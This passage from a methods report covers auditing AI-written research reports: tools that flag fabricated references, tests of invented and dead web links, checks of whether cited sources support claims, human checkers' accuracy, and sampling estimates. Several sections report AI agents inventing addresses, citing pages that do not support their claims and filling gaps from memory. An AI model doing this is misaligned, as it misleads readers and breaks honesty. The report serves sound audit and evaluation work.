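| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
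| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| CiteTracer, from labelled files | Li and colleagues | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 34 of 1,023 (3%) |
| CiteTracer, from PDFs | Li and colleagues | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (7%) |
| RefChecker | July 2026 review | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | July 2026 review | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
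| Hallucinator | July 2026 review | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | July 2026 review | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | July 2026 review | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

In their July 2026 review, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. Three tools caught nearly all the faulty references but also flagged 39 to 51 percent of the real ones. HalRef flagged real references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags did not help identify faulty references in this test. Badalova and Mayr attribute such failures to errors in reading PDFs, gaps in the databases and limits on database requests. Only 33 of the references were faulty, so small differences between the tools may be due to chance.

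CiteTracer had the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 3.3 percent when it worked from labelled files. At İlter's fabrication rate, only about one in 25 of its flags would be correct. Its false alarms roughly doubled when it extracted the references from PDFs. These results also come from tests on artificial references, which Li and colleagues made by altering details of real ones, and such tests can be a poor guide to performance on messier material. In Shi and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in an artificial set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 that came from actual papers and preprints.

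Li and colleagues also tried CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. It flagged 929 and set the other 28 aside for a person to check. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that searches a single index and caught 94 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references. Both catch rates are good, but a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score on these sets, because they contain no real works with which to measure false alarms.

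The results also depend on the kind of error in the test. Hallucinator caught 88 percent of the faulty references in the July review but only 24 percent of those in Li and colleagues' labelled files. It flags references based on their title and authors, but many of Li and colleagues' references had a wrong year, venue or identifier.

Khajavi and colleagues tested these kinds of error separately on 792 physics citations. Their checker had an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100 on invented works but 81.7 on real works with altered details, which are easy to confuse with acceptable variations in style. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, and the second share depends on how common errors are. Nearly two thirds of the test citations were corrupted, so these scores don't apply to a corpus in which about one reference in 700 is fabricated.

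*HALLMARK* found false-alarm rates from 5.0 to 70.2 percent for language models that judge references from memory. Rewording the instructions could change a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Most models did worse on papers published after their training data ended, with GPT-5.1's rate rising from 41.1 to 75.9 percent. This is a serious drawback for checking research reports, which often cite recent work.

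In the most promising design in *HALLMARK*, a rule-based program first checks every reference, then a language model with search tools examines only those the program leaves undecided. The best version caught 99.0 percent of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the real ones. *HALLMARK* treats this performance as an upper bound because its team developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

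A second check on the flagged references can also help. In the worked example, if it cleared 90 percent of the false alarms and kept every correct flag, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 20 percent to about 72 percent. The gain would be smaller if both checks used the same index, because a real work missing from that index would be wrongly flagged both times.

### Web addresses

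Agent-written reports often cite web pages that no scholarly index lists, so the checker has to test the address. Rao and colleagues counted invented addresses separately from dead ones, which no longer open but have an old copy in the Wayback Machine. They did not count a page as a failure if the server returned an access-forbidden error, because many sites block automated visitors.

The mix of dead and invented addresses varied greatly among the ten systems from 2025:

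| System | Failed to open | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deep research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

A dead address suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index, while an invented one suggests that the model composed the address itself. For GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models with search, every failed address was classed as invented. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models did not take their addresses from search results, but could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

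They also tested 168,021 addresses that three newer models had cited in answers to questions from 32 fields. The share that failed to open ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0 percent in mathematics to 17.4 percent in medicine, so link-test results from one subject may be a poor guide to another.

Blocked pages can distort these rates more than dead ones. Depending on the model, servers refused access to 6.6 to 17.0 percent of the addresses, many of them belonging to academic publishers. Reddit, which restricts automated requests, also accounted for 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses. Rao and colleagues opened some of the Reddit pages by hand and counted every Reddit address as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5 percent. Counting them all as failures would have raised the rate to 26.7 percent.

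A real web browser can settle many of the cases that a simpler link test cannot. Rao and colleagues' link-testing tool could not classify about 20 percent of the distinct addresses. When they opened 600 of these in an automated browser, 32 percent displayed normally, 57 percent led to a working site that blocked access to the page, and 11 percent were dead. If the hypothetical corpus had 2 million addresses and the same proportions, the simpler test would leave about 400,000 unclassified, of which about 44,000 would be dead.

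An address that opens may still lead to the wrong page. Some sites send visitors to their home page when an article is missing, and others display an error message that software mistakes for a normal page. The checker should compare the page's title with the one in the reference, as it does for a DOI. It should also save a dated copy, because pages disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 were no longer accessible.

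## Checking that a source supports the claim

A support check compares a source with the claim that cites it. A working link and a matching title show only that the source exists. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of AI citations that passed a support check ranged from 17 to 94 percent. Much of that spread comes from how researchers paired claims with sources and what they accepted as support. In medical writing by human authors, about one citation in six misreports its source in some way.

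### The steps of a support check

The checker first divides the text into claims and pairs each claim with its citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model do both and merge statements that take the same fact from the same page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based program that finds the citation marks in the report's formatting and splits the text into sentences. Such a program cannot misquote the report, but it treats a sentence containing several claims as one claim.

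Splitting causes several problems. In the invented paragraph about the Harrow Bridge, the second sentence begins "It replaced a ferry", and a judge who sees only that sentence doesn't know what "it" is. The third sentence gives the wrong year for the deck and the right one for the piers, so it scores zero out of one if graded as a sentence and one out of two if graded as a pair of claims. Splitting can also drop conditions, which is harder to notice. If a report states that a drug shrank tumours in mice and the splitter keeps only "the drug shrank tumours", the checker grades a claim that isn't in the report. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* therefore require the judge to preserve every condition, date, scale and denominator.

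Writers also often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. Onweller and colleagues' program applies such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. If the bridge paragraph cited only the county budget, at the end, the program would test all four sentences against the budget. Only one would pass, because the budget covers only the repainting and the lamps, so the paragraph would score 25 percent. A checker that applied the citation to the last sentence alone would score the same paragraph at 100 percent and record the other three sentences as uncited.

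The definition of a "nearby" citation matters less for models that cite each claim separately. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports the share of clinical claims with a citation nearby, under several definitions of "nearby". For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from 48 percent under the narrowest definition to 86 percent under the widest. For the much newer Claude Opus 5, it rose only from 97.9 to 98.3 percent.

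Next, the checker has to obtain the source's text, which can fail even when the address is good. Rao and colleagues used an automated browser to audit pages that had blocked their link test, and found that 99.7 percent were live. A support checker that can't get past the block can't read the page. Other pages show only an abstract when the claim rests on a table in the full article. Extracting text from a PDF can scramble tables and formulas, so *CompareDR* doesn't rely on an unverified extraction alone for exact arithmetic. It also doesn't accept search-engine snippets as evidence.

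The checker then looks for the relevant passage. A 200-page document may support a claim in a single line, and a checker that reads only the opening pages can miss it. The search is much easier if the writing agent recorded the exact words it relied on, because software can look for those words in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, 97.9 percent of Claude Opus 5's claims and all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's came with a quotation that software found in the source.

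A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim it is cited for, so a person or an AI judge has to compare the two. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight AI judges on a deliberately hard set of citations, of which 18.4 percent supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores for support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Judging whether a source was on the right topic was easier, with the best judge scoring 0.91.

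### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of all claims whose citations support them, so a claim with no citation lowers recall.

Suppose a report makes ten factual claims. Six have one citation each, one has two, and three have none, for a total of eight citations. Five of the six single citations support their claims. Only one of the two citations on the seventh claim supports it.

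| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 6 supporting citations out of 8 | 75% |
| Citation recall | 6 supported claims out of 10 | 60% |

Deleting the useless second citation would raise precision to 86 percent and leave recall unchanged. An agent could also cite one easy claim correctly, leave the other nine uncited, and score 100 percent precision but 10 percent recall.

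Some systems have low recall because they cite very little. *DREAM* (2026) scored an open-source research agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 at 58 out of 100 for factuality but under 5 for citation integrity, mainly because the agent rarely tied its claims to particular sources. Checking whether its few citations support its claims would reveal little about the rest of the text.

Both measures also depend on whether the judge may combine sources. A report might state that one city grew faster than another and cite a census page for each. The two pages support the comparison only when read together. *CompareDR* allows joint evidence, provided that the judge adds no missing premise. Du et al. and Onweller et al. test each citation separately, so a strict judge would fail both citations.

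Some studies use "recall" differently. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), it means the share of relevant papers that a small model found, where the relevant papers are those that human authors had cited. In one setting, the cited source supported 58 percent of the model's cited claims, but the model found only 40 percent of the relevant papers. An audit of the citations alone would not have revealed this low recall.

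### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at PwC published the most detailed comparison of models in May 2026. They ran 14 models as research agents with web search. For every citation, software checked whether the link worked, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

For the 11 commercial models, 94 to 100 percent of the links worked and 81 to 96 percent of the pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support and GPT-5 Mini worst. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94 percent of its pages were relevant, but fewer than half supported the sentence that cited them. The three openly available models often failed to produce a cited report at all. A reader who tests a report by opening a few links and glancing at the headlines would greatly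 overestimate how well its sources support it.

One reason may be that models don't always take a claim from the page they cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss on a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), Yu, Tang and colleagues describe a related failure in which an agent fills gaps in its evidence from memory.

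Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. Support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92 percent of the links worked and more than 92 percent of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in support to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine mixes up which information came from which source.

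That may be right, but the test itself could produce some of the same pattern. A longer search probably leads to more sentences that combine several sources, and those sentences score worse when each source is tested alone, even if the sources jointly support them. The samples also seem to be small. Citation counts aren't reported for each depth, but Claude's three scores at ten tool calls were 92.3, 92.3 and 74.4 percent, which fits 36, 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. On 39 citations, the 95 percent confidence interval around 74.4 percent runs from about 59 to 85 percent, so Claude's steady decline is much less certain than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's fall from 79 to 17 percent is too large to be ordinary sampling error, though a few bad reports could have caused it.

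The main comparison has similar gaps. Onweller and colleagues list 130 queries, but they probably scored each model on fewer. The share of queries on which a model produced valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5's 83.3 percent, for example, fits 25 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130.

A citation passes if the page supports the facts or is consistent with them, and fails if the page contradicts them, does not mention them or leaves the judge uncertain. The resulting scores of 39 to 77 percent are rates of support, although the paper calls them "factual accuracy". They somewhat understate support if the judge was often unsure.

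The judge may also not have received the whole source. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. They give no length for the support test. If they used the same cutoff there, the judge would have marked any claim unsupported if its evidence came later in the source, and claims citing long reports and scientific papers would have been affected most. Broken links can explain only a few percentage points of the shortfall, since at least 94 percent of the commercial models' links worked.

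The judge is the least certain part. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not give its error rate. If it wrongly failed one in five supported citations and made no other mistakes, the measured share of supported citations would be 48 percent when the true share was 60 percent.

### Why other benchmarks give different scores

Du and colleagues found much higher rates a year earlier. They collected reports on 100 research tasks written by experts in 22 fields, and measured citation precision, which they call citation accuracy. Thirteen of the 16 systems scored between 78 and 94 percent. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 78 percent, Google's 81 percent and Perplexity's 90 percent.

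The pairing step is a more likely cause of the difference than models becoming so much worse at citing between 2025 and 2026. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from *DeepResearch Bench* and the rest from BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. Du and colleagues had a model extract each statement with the web address cited for it, while PwC's program treated one citation as covering a run of earlier sentences. Du and colleagues also tested finished products and models with their makers' own search tools, whereas Onweller and colleagues put every model into an agent with the same citation instructions. Neither team graded the other's reports, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

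The earlier method gave two of Perplexity's Sonar models only 39 and 49 percent, so it was not simply lenient. The Sonar results also count against the simple trade-off between the number of citations and their quality that Onweller and colleagues suggest after comparing providers. The weaker Sonar model averaged 8 supported citations per task, while Google's agent averaged 111 with twice the precision.

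The measured rate of unsupported output also depends on whether auditors count individual statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that tested seven models. About 30 percent of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, while 50 to 90 percent of the responses from the seven models were not fully supported.

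*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has a citation quality score, on which the best system reached 64.6 percent. This score measures something different from what the other two studies measured. For each of 100 tasks, experts wrote an average of 39 criteria, about five of them about citations. The citation criteria mostly test whether the report cites the right primary documents, such as a company's regulatory filing. A report that cited a newspaper for a figure from that filing could pass a support check on every sentence and still lose these points.

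*DRACO* also weights the criteria and subtracts points for faults. Suppose a task has four desirable citations worth 10 points each and one fault worth minus 10. A report that includes three of the citations and has the fault scores (30 − 10) / 40, or 50 percent, although it meets three of the five criteria. The best unweighted citation score in the benchmark was 76.0 percent.

Perplexity made the test hard on purpose. It drew the tasks from requests where users had been unhappy with its product's previous answer, and it sent criteria back for revision if its own agent scored above 90 percent on them, which happened with about 45 percent of the tasks. So the 64.6 percent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary citations are good.

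Changing the judge shifts *DRACO* scores as much as most differences between systems do. Perplexity's best agent scored 50.4 percent overall with GPT-5.2 as judge, 70.5 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although all three judges ranked it first. Steel.dev's *DRACO* leaderboard (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4 percent under one judge and 58.8 percent under another. Claude Mythos 5 led that leaderboard in June 2026 with 86.4 percent, but citations are a small part of the overall score.

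| Study | What passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The cited page gives enough evidence for the statement | 78–94% for most systems |
| Onweller and colleagues | The cited page supports the facts in the sentence, and doubt counts as failure | 39–77% for commercial models |
| *DRACO* | The report cites the primary documents that experts asked for | 65% for the best system |

In the hypothetical corpus of 2 million cited claims, about 120,000 claims would be unsupported if precision were 94 percent, and about 1.2 million if it were 39 percent. An auditor can't learn from a benchmark which figure is closer and has to measure the corpus itself. Published results for newer models do not narrow the range much. *Verifiable by Construction*, from September 2026, reports near-perfect quotation rates, which suggest that current models can point to real passages when asked, but those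 rates do not measure whether the passages support the claims.

### How often human authors misreport a source

Researchers have checked citations in medical writing since the 1980s. They use "quotation" to mean any claim credited to a source, even if it doesn't repeat the source's words. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies with 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9 percent were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0 percent).

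About half of these errors were major, meaning the source did not back the claim at all. In one example, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. Major errors made up 8.0 percent of all quotations and minor errors 7.8 percent. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another 5.3 percent of quotations cited a work that was quoting the original, which many of the studies also count as an error. These shares come from different sets of studies, so they do not add up to the total.

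The rate has not improved in four decades. It was slightly lower in journals with a higher impact factor, and it varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent.

By these figures, the best commercial model in Onweller and colleagues' test, with 23 percent of its citations failing, did only somewhat worse than human authors, while the worst, with 61 percent failing, did much worse. Some systems in *DeepResearch Bench* had lower failure rates than humans. These comparisons are inexact because people, usually two independent raters, checked the citations in the medical studies, while AI judges graded the machine-written reports using whatever text the software had fetched. An AI judge that compares every number would probably fail the example of the 42 patients, but it would pass most second-hand citations because the cited page does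 contain the claim.

The human error rate is still a useful comparison for a client who assumes that a sound corpus has no bad citations. If people had written the 2 million cited claims and made errors at the medical rate, about 338,000 claims would misreport their source, 160,000 of them seriously.

### Supported claims that are wrong

A claim can match its source and still be false, as PolitiFact's mistaken criticism of Grokipedia showed. Agents are prone to making such claims because they may not look for sources that disagree. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on the first or most prominent sources they find and repeat a contested statement in the final report without checking it against the others. To catch such a claim, an auditor has to search separately for corrections, newer editions and contrary findings. If the dispute is still open, the auditor also needs a specialist,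 who may also be wrong.

A claim can pass a support check even when its source is wrong. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations were wrong. If an agent wrote "about a quarter of quotations in medical journals are wrong" and cited that article, the claim would pass any support check. But some of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references instead of the number of quotations, and each reference is quoted about 1.6 times on average. Jergas and Baethge adjusted for this in 2025 and got a rate of 17.0 percent for the original 28 studies.

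An agent that found both articles could make a worse mistake by writing that the error rate fell from 25.4 percent in 2015 to 16.9 percent in 2025, with a correct citation for each number. A checker that split the sentence into two claims would pass both, but the rate did not fall. The abstract that gives the 16.9 percent figure also reports that accuracy has not improved.

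## How accurate human checkers are

People who check claims make mistakes, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did, but audits usually treat their verdicts as the truth. An auditor can measure these mistakes by hiding claims with known answers among the rest, or compare two checkers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed.

Agreement between checkers is a poor measure of their accuracy, because two people who overlook the same error also agree. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of graduate students classify citation errors in 50 sentences from AI reports. The pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.71, which suggests they applied the categories fairly consistently.

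### Specialists working alone

For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the area they would check, such as public health or control theory. Each student wrote six research questions for deep research agents to answer, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students. The students judged about 40 claims per report against the wider literature.

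About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests: 120 planted errors and 23 correct claims. Huang and colleagues made the errors by altering sentences from the reports. In one, "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria became one per 300. In another, persistence went from one factor in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. The students knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay.

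They got 87 of the 143 right, or 60.8 percent. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 percent, because most of the hidden claims were errors. For the same reason, 60.8 percent is not an estimate of the students' accuracy on ordinary claims. Huang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the planted errors and the correct claims, but the totals limit the possibilities:

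| If the students accepted | They caught | Accuracy if 27% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 correct claims | 64 of 120 errors (53%) | 87% |
| 12 of the 23 correct claims | 75 of 120 errors (63%) | 55% |

The 27 percent is the share of unsupported claims in the test set once the planted errors are removed. Whichever row is more accurate, the students missed more than a third of the planted errors.

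### Ruling on disputes

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score, in which the students' verdicts serve as a provisional answer key. An AI checker judges the same claims and, wherever it disagrees with the key, submits its own verdict with evidence. The student compares this evidence with the reasons already on record and changes the key only if the AI's case is stronger. The AI checker gets its score only after these revisions, and the next checker starts from the revised key.

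After the initial round, the students audited three increasingly capable AI checkers without being told how good each was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 percent, then about 86 percent, then 90.9 percent.

In the first of these audits, the students got 56 claims wrong. The AI checker was right about 40 of them, and the students accepted 32 of its corrections. Both were wrong about the other 16, which stayed wrong because the procedure reopens a claim only when the person and the AI disagree. The AI was also wrong about 23 claims that the students had right, and they switched to its answer on only four.

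The gain is hard to attribute to the AI evidence alone, because no comparison group rechecked the claims without it. The students also had more time and a fresh look at each claim. Becoming more suspicious would also have raised their scores, since 84 percent of the hidden claims were errors, and so would deferring to a checker that was usually right. Their resistance in the first audit is evidence that they didn't always defer, but there is no similar breakdown for the later, more persuasive checkers.

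Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A checker can often catch an altered number by looking up the source, but a natural error may come from a source that is itself misleading. The result is good evidence that specialists can do much better as auditors than they did alone, but it doesn't show that the final key is 90.9 percent correct on natural claims.

The audits took less of the experts' time than the initial checking, which accounted for 65.5 percent of it on the test set. In a simulation using the same data, ruling on a random half of the disputes in each round still brought the final accuracy to 85.3 percent.

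### Using planted errors to measure a checker

Researchers tested human reviewers with planted errors long before AI reports existed. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

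To run such a test, an auditor alters some claims in a copy of the corpus and counts how many the checker catches. Confirming that a change made a sentence false is much quicker than verifying an unknown claim. The test also needs claims known to be correct, to show whether the checker rejects too many of them.

Auditors can then use the catch rate to correct a count of real errors. Suppose the auditor who found 50 wrong claims in a random sample of 1,000 also caught 70 of 100 planted errors. The sample then contains an estimated 71 wrong claims (50 / 0.7), which raises the estimated error rate from 5 percent to 7.1 percent. In the hypothetical corpus, that is about 143,000 wrong claims instead of 100,000. The calculation assumes that all 50 are real errors, so someone should confirm them first.

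A single catch rate can mislead if some kinds of error are harder to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests scaling up each kind separately. In this example, the auditor might have caught 45 of 50 planted wrong numbers but only 25 of 50 planted sentences that had lost a qualifier:

| Kind of error | Catch rate | Real errors found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
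| Wrong number | 90% | 18 | 20 |
| Lost qualifier | 50% | 32 | 64 |
| Both | 70% | 50 | 84 |

The estimated error rate is now 8.4 percent, but this is a rough figure. Catching 25 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of 37 to 63 percent, so the number of lost qualifiers could be anywhere from about 50 to 87.

Litvak says the method fails for errors that nobody catches. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. The correction would divide by the catch rate, which is zero for these errors, so the papers could contain any number of similar omissions.

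The measured catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. Litvak had to discard his first set because the models found the errors too easily. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. An auditor can reduce this problem by modelling the planted errors on natural errors already found in the same corpus.

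### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two people who check the same text separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, without planting errors in it first. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an 1896 study of fish. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

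Suppose Ana finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. Ana found 20 of Ben's 30, so her catch rate appears to be two thirds. If her 40 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. Together they found 50 different errors, which leaves 10 unfound. In general, if the checkers find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

The estimate is uncertain because the numbers are so small. Webster and Kemp's refined formula gives an estimate of 11.6 unfound errors, with a standard deviation of 6.2. They also give a real example in which two people searched just over 8,000 papers for relevant ones. One found 177 and the other 265, with 171 in common, so the search had probably missed only about four.

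The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the reports contain 100 errors, but Ana and Ben can't detect 40 of them because the evidence is in a dataset they can't open. Ana finds two thirds of the other 60 and Ben finds half, so their lists again have 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, which implies that 10 errors remain unfound, but the actual number is 50. Errors that are hard but not impossible for both people to find also lower the estimate, though by less, because both lists contain mostly easy errors and so overlap more. Webster and Kemp therefore treat the estimate as a lower bound in such cases.

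Litvak's results show how strong this effect can be. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 AI reviewers he ranks. If the reviewers had missed errors independently, each error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all of them.

A person and an AI may make a better pair. In the first *DeepFact* audit, the students' initial verdicts were right on 87 hidden claims and the AI checker's were right on 104. Both were right on 64. The formula gives a total of 141 claims from these correct verdicts, close to the actual 143, so the two made their mistakes almost independently. However, the test was favourable because Huang and colleagues had chosen claims that a checker could verify.

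False alarms make the estimate too high instead. If five of Ben's 30 errors were not errors, the total should be 40 × 25 / 20, or 50 instead of 60. The estimate is also too high if Ana and Ben describe one error so differently that nobody recognises the match. Both lists therefore need careful review before anyone applies the formula.

### Trusting the AI too much

Many people don't check AI text at all. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of AI chat systems rarely opened the references but were still highly satisfied with the answers. ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12 percent. Of 30 peer reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. A lack of complaints about a corpus is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

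People who do check can be misled by the help they get. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person saw either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an AI explanation of the answer. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

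| What the checker saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 60% |

Checkers can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors, because people who saw the AI explanation also accepted about 98 percent of the correct answers. In a corpus with 5 percent wrong claims, such a checker would be about 95 percent accurate but miss three in five of the wrong claims. The experiment was a severe test, since Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. The AI's role was more like that of a writing agent defending its own report than that of an impartial second reviewer.

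Showing human checkers an AI's evidence without its verdict seems safer than showing them both. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers check sentences written by Gemini, including the 280 on which an AI checker was least confident. On those 280, seeing the AI's search results and quotations raised workers' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent where the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided workers where the AI was wrong. The benefit of the evidence disappeared as the workers gained practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI suggestions helped people mainly when they were right.

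The *DeepFact* students saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdicts, yet kept 19 of the 23 correct answers that the first AI checker disputed. They knew the subject, had been warned that the AI could be wrong, and had already recorded their own verdicts. An auditor can easily copy that last step by having checkers record a verdict from the source before they see the AI's evidence. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI advice less blindly if they had to decide before seeing it.

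### How long a verdict takes

The time per claim varies about thirtyfold between these studies:

| Study | Task | Working time per claim | Time for 2 million claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Compare an answer with one article | 46 seconds | 25,000 hours |
| Jain and colleagues | Research a sentence online | 2.4 minutes | 79,000 hours |
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | Three people each judge a claim from supplied web pages | 9 minutes | 300,000 hours |
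| Huang and colleagues | Check a specialist claim, then audit AI objections | 25 minutes | 850,000 hours |

AI assistance can reduce these times considerably. In *FactReview* (2026), graduate students reviewing research papers alone found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes, or about one every 17 minutes. With a report from the FactReview system, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, or about one every three minutes. We can't tell from these counts whether the students stopped looking for problems that the report had missed. An auditor can find out by planting errors that the AI tool fails to flag and counting how many the assisted checkers still catch.

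## Estimating an error rate from a random sample

An auditor who checks 1,000 randomly chosen claims and finds 50 wrong can be fairly confident that between 3.8 and 6.5 percent of the claims in the corpus are wrong, whether it contains 20,000 claims or 2 million. This estimate is much less reliable if the 1,000 claims came from a few reports, or if the auditor kept checking until the figure looked good.

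### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. The auditor numbers the claims in the saved copy of the corpus from 1 to 2 million, has a computer draw 1,000 different random numbers and checks the claims with those numbers. Opening a few reports and picking claims by eye does not produce a random sample, because people notice some kinds of claim more than others.

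The list of claims also has to include everything the audit is meant to cover. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can't find items missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, a sample of cited claims can't reveal errors in the uncited ones.

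The size of the corpus hardly matters. If 5 percent of claims are wrong, each draw has a 5 percent chance of hitting a wrong one, whether there are 100,000 of them among 2 million or 1,000 among 20,000. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's error rate typically falls from the true rate, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − *n*/*N*)

where *p* is the true error rate, *n* the number of claims checked and *N* the number in the corpus. Only the second factor depends on *N*. With 1,000 claims checked, it is 0.975 for a corpus of 20,000 claims and 0.99975 for one of 2 million, so the larger corpus makes the estimate less precise by about 2.5 percent. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors that the number of items has "virtually no effect" on the sample they need unless it is very small.

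A confidence interval turns the result into a range. The Wilson interval is a good choice for error rates because it also works when errors are rare. If *p* now stands for the error rate in the sample and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

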